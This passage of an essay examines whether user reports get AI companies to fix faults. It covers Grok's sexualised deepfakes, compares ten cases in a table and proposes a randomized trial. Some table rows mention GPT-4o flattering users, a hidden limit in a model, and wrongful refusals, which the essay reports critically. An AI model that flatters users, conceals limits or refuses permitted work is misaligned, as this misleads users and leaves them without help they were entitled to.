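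Relying on reports also moves work from the company to the people it has harmed. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at about 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days. If finding and reporting one image takes five minutes, about 950 people would have had to work around the clock to keep up. Even under the Take It Down Act, the deadline for removing an image starts only after someone finds it and makes a valid request.

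xAI and X went further and argued that responsibility lay with users. They told the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes the commissioner's view that the safeguards should have existed from the start and "not after the harms".

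User reports are most defensible as a supplement to tests that the company has already paid for. Companies will never predict every fault, so supporters of user reporting can reasonably argue that somebody has to report the ones they miss, such as an odd failure in Welsh. That argument is a weak excuse for a tool that edits photographs of strangers, since people had been making fake nudes with AI for years and at least one expert says he warned xAI.

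### The cases side by side

| Case | Who noticed | Who confirmed it | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's photo cropping, 2020 | Users | Twitter | Phones showed standard photos in full | About six months to the first trial |
| YouTube's recommendations, 2021 | Volunteers | Mozilla | Nothing that YouTube linked to the study | No known result |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Members of the public | Judges at the event | No fixes published | Report the next year |
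| YouTube's controls, 2022 | Volunteers | Mozilla, though YouTube disputed it | Nothing known | No known result |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Some expert testers, then users | OpenAI | The earlier version returned | About five days |
| GPT-4o's removal, 2025 | Users | OpenAI | A promise to restore the model | Three days |
| ChatGPT's safety routing, 2025 | Users | OpenAI | A public explanation; routing continued | One day |
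| Grok's images, 2025–26 | People in the pictures and other X users | The companies, researchers and Canada's commissioner | Limits on the public account, and later on the app | 11 and 17 days for the first two limits |
| Claude Code's faults, 2026 | Users | Anthropic | Anthropic fixed the faults | Nearly seven weeks from first fault to last fix |
| Fable 5's hidden limit, 2026 | Researchers, from Anthropic's own document | Anthropic | A visible notice | One day |

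The quickest changes were easy to make because OpenAI already had the old versions of GPT-4o and Anthropic already had a system for switching models visibly. The people complaining in those cases were also customers. The two YouTube studies had the most careful evidence on the users' side but no known effect on the product. This suggests that how easily a company can make a change and the threat of losing customers matter more than the quality of the proof, although ten well-known cases are far too few to establish it.

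None of these companies is known to have paid a fine over the fault in the table. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two fines under the Digital Services Act so far, and the one against X came in December 2025, before the wave of Grok images.

### A trial that could settle the question

A consumer organisation and a regulator could test user participation on different companies' chatbots, such as shopping assistants and homework helpers. Independent testers would first look for faults in each chatbot and keep the list secret. Researchers could then see which of those faults no user reported, which case histories leave out.

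They would assign the products at random to four groups:

- **Ordinary feedback:** users have only the existing feedback button.
- **User panel:** a paid and varied panel also tests the product and sends the company standard reports.
- **User panel with a duty to reply:** the company must also answer each report publicly within 30 days, and a regulator receives a copy and can act on it.
- **Experts with a duty to reply:** professional testers replace the panel, with the same budget and the same rules.

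Researchers would record how soon each company learned of a fault, whether it gave a reason the testers could check, whether the fault was still fixed after six months, and whether the regulator imposed a consequence. Everyone involved would keep the findings from the press until the 30 days were over, except in cases of immediate danger. The delay would help separate the effect of the reports from that of bad publicity.

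Suppose companies normally fix 40% of such faults and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. The formula for comparing two proportions gives about 94 faults per group. But faults in the same product tend to be fixed or left unfixed together. With five faults per product and a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.1 between them, each group needs about 132 faults, or 27 products, which makes 108 products across the four groups. The trial should count only faults in the part that the deployer controls, such as its system prompt, because if a developer such as OpenAI fixed its underlying model, the fault would disappear from all four groups at once.

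The testers would also send each product a fixed set of dangerous requests before and after the trial. If the panel got wrongful refusals fixed but the product then complied with more of the dangerous requests, participation would have weakened the safeguards. Researchers should record the hours users spend and provide a way for people without an account to report harm.

If the user panel got more faults fixed than ordinary feedback did, participation would work even without legal force. If results improved only in the groups with a duty to reply, the duty would explain most of the improvement. And if the experts and the panel did equally well under that duty, the case for involving users would depend on whether they found faults the experts missed.

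There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups like this. A regulator could instead impose and lift the duty to reply for randomly chosen types of fault and compare the results within each company.
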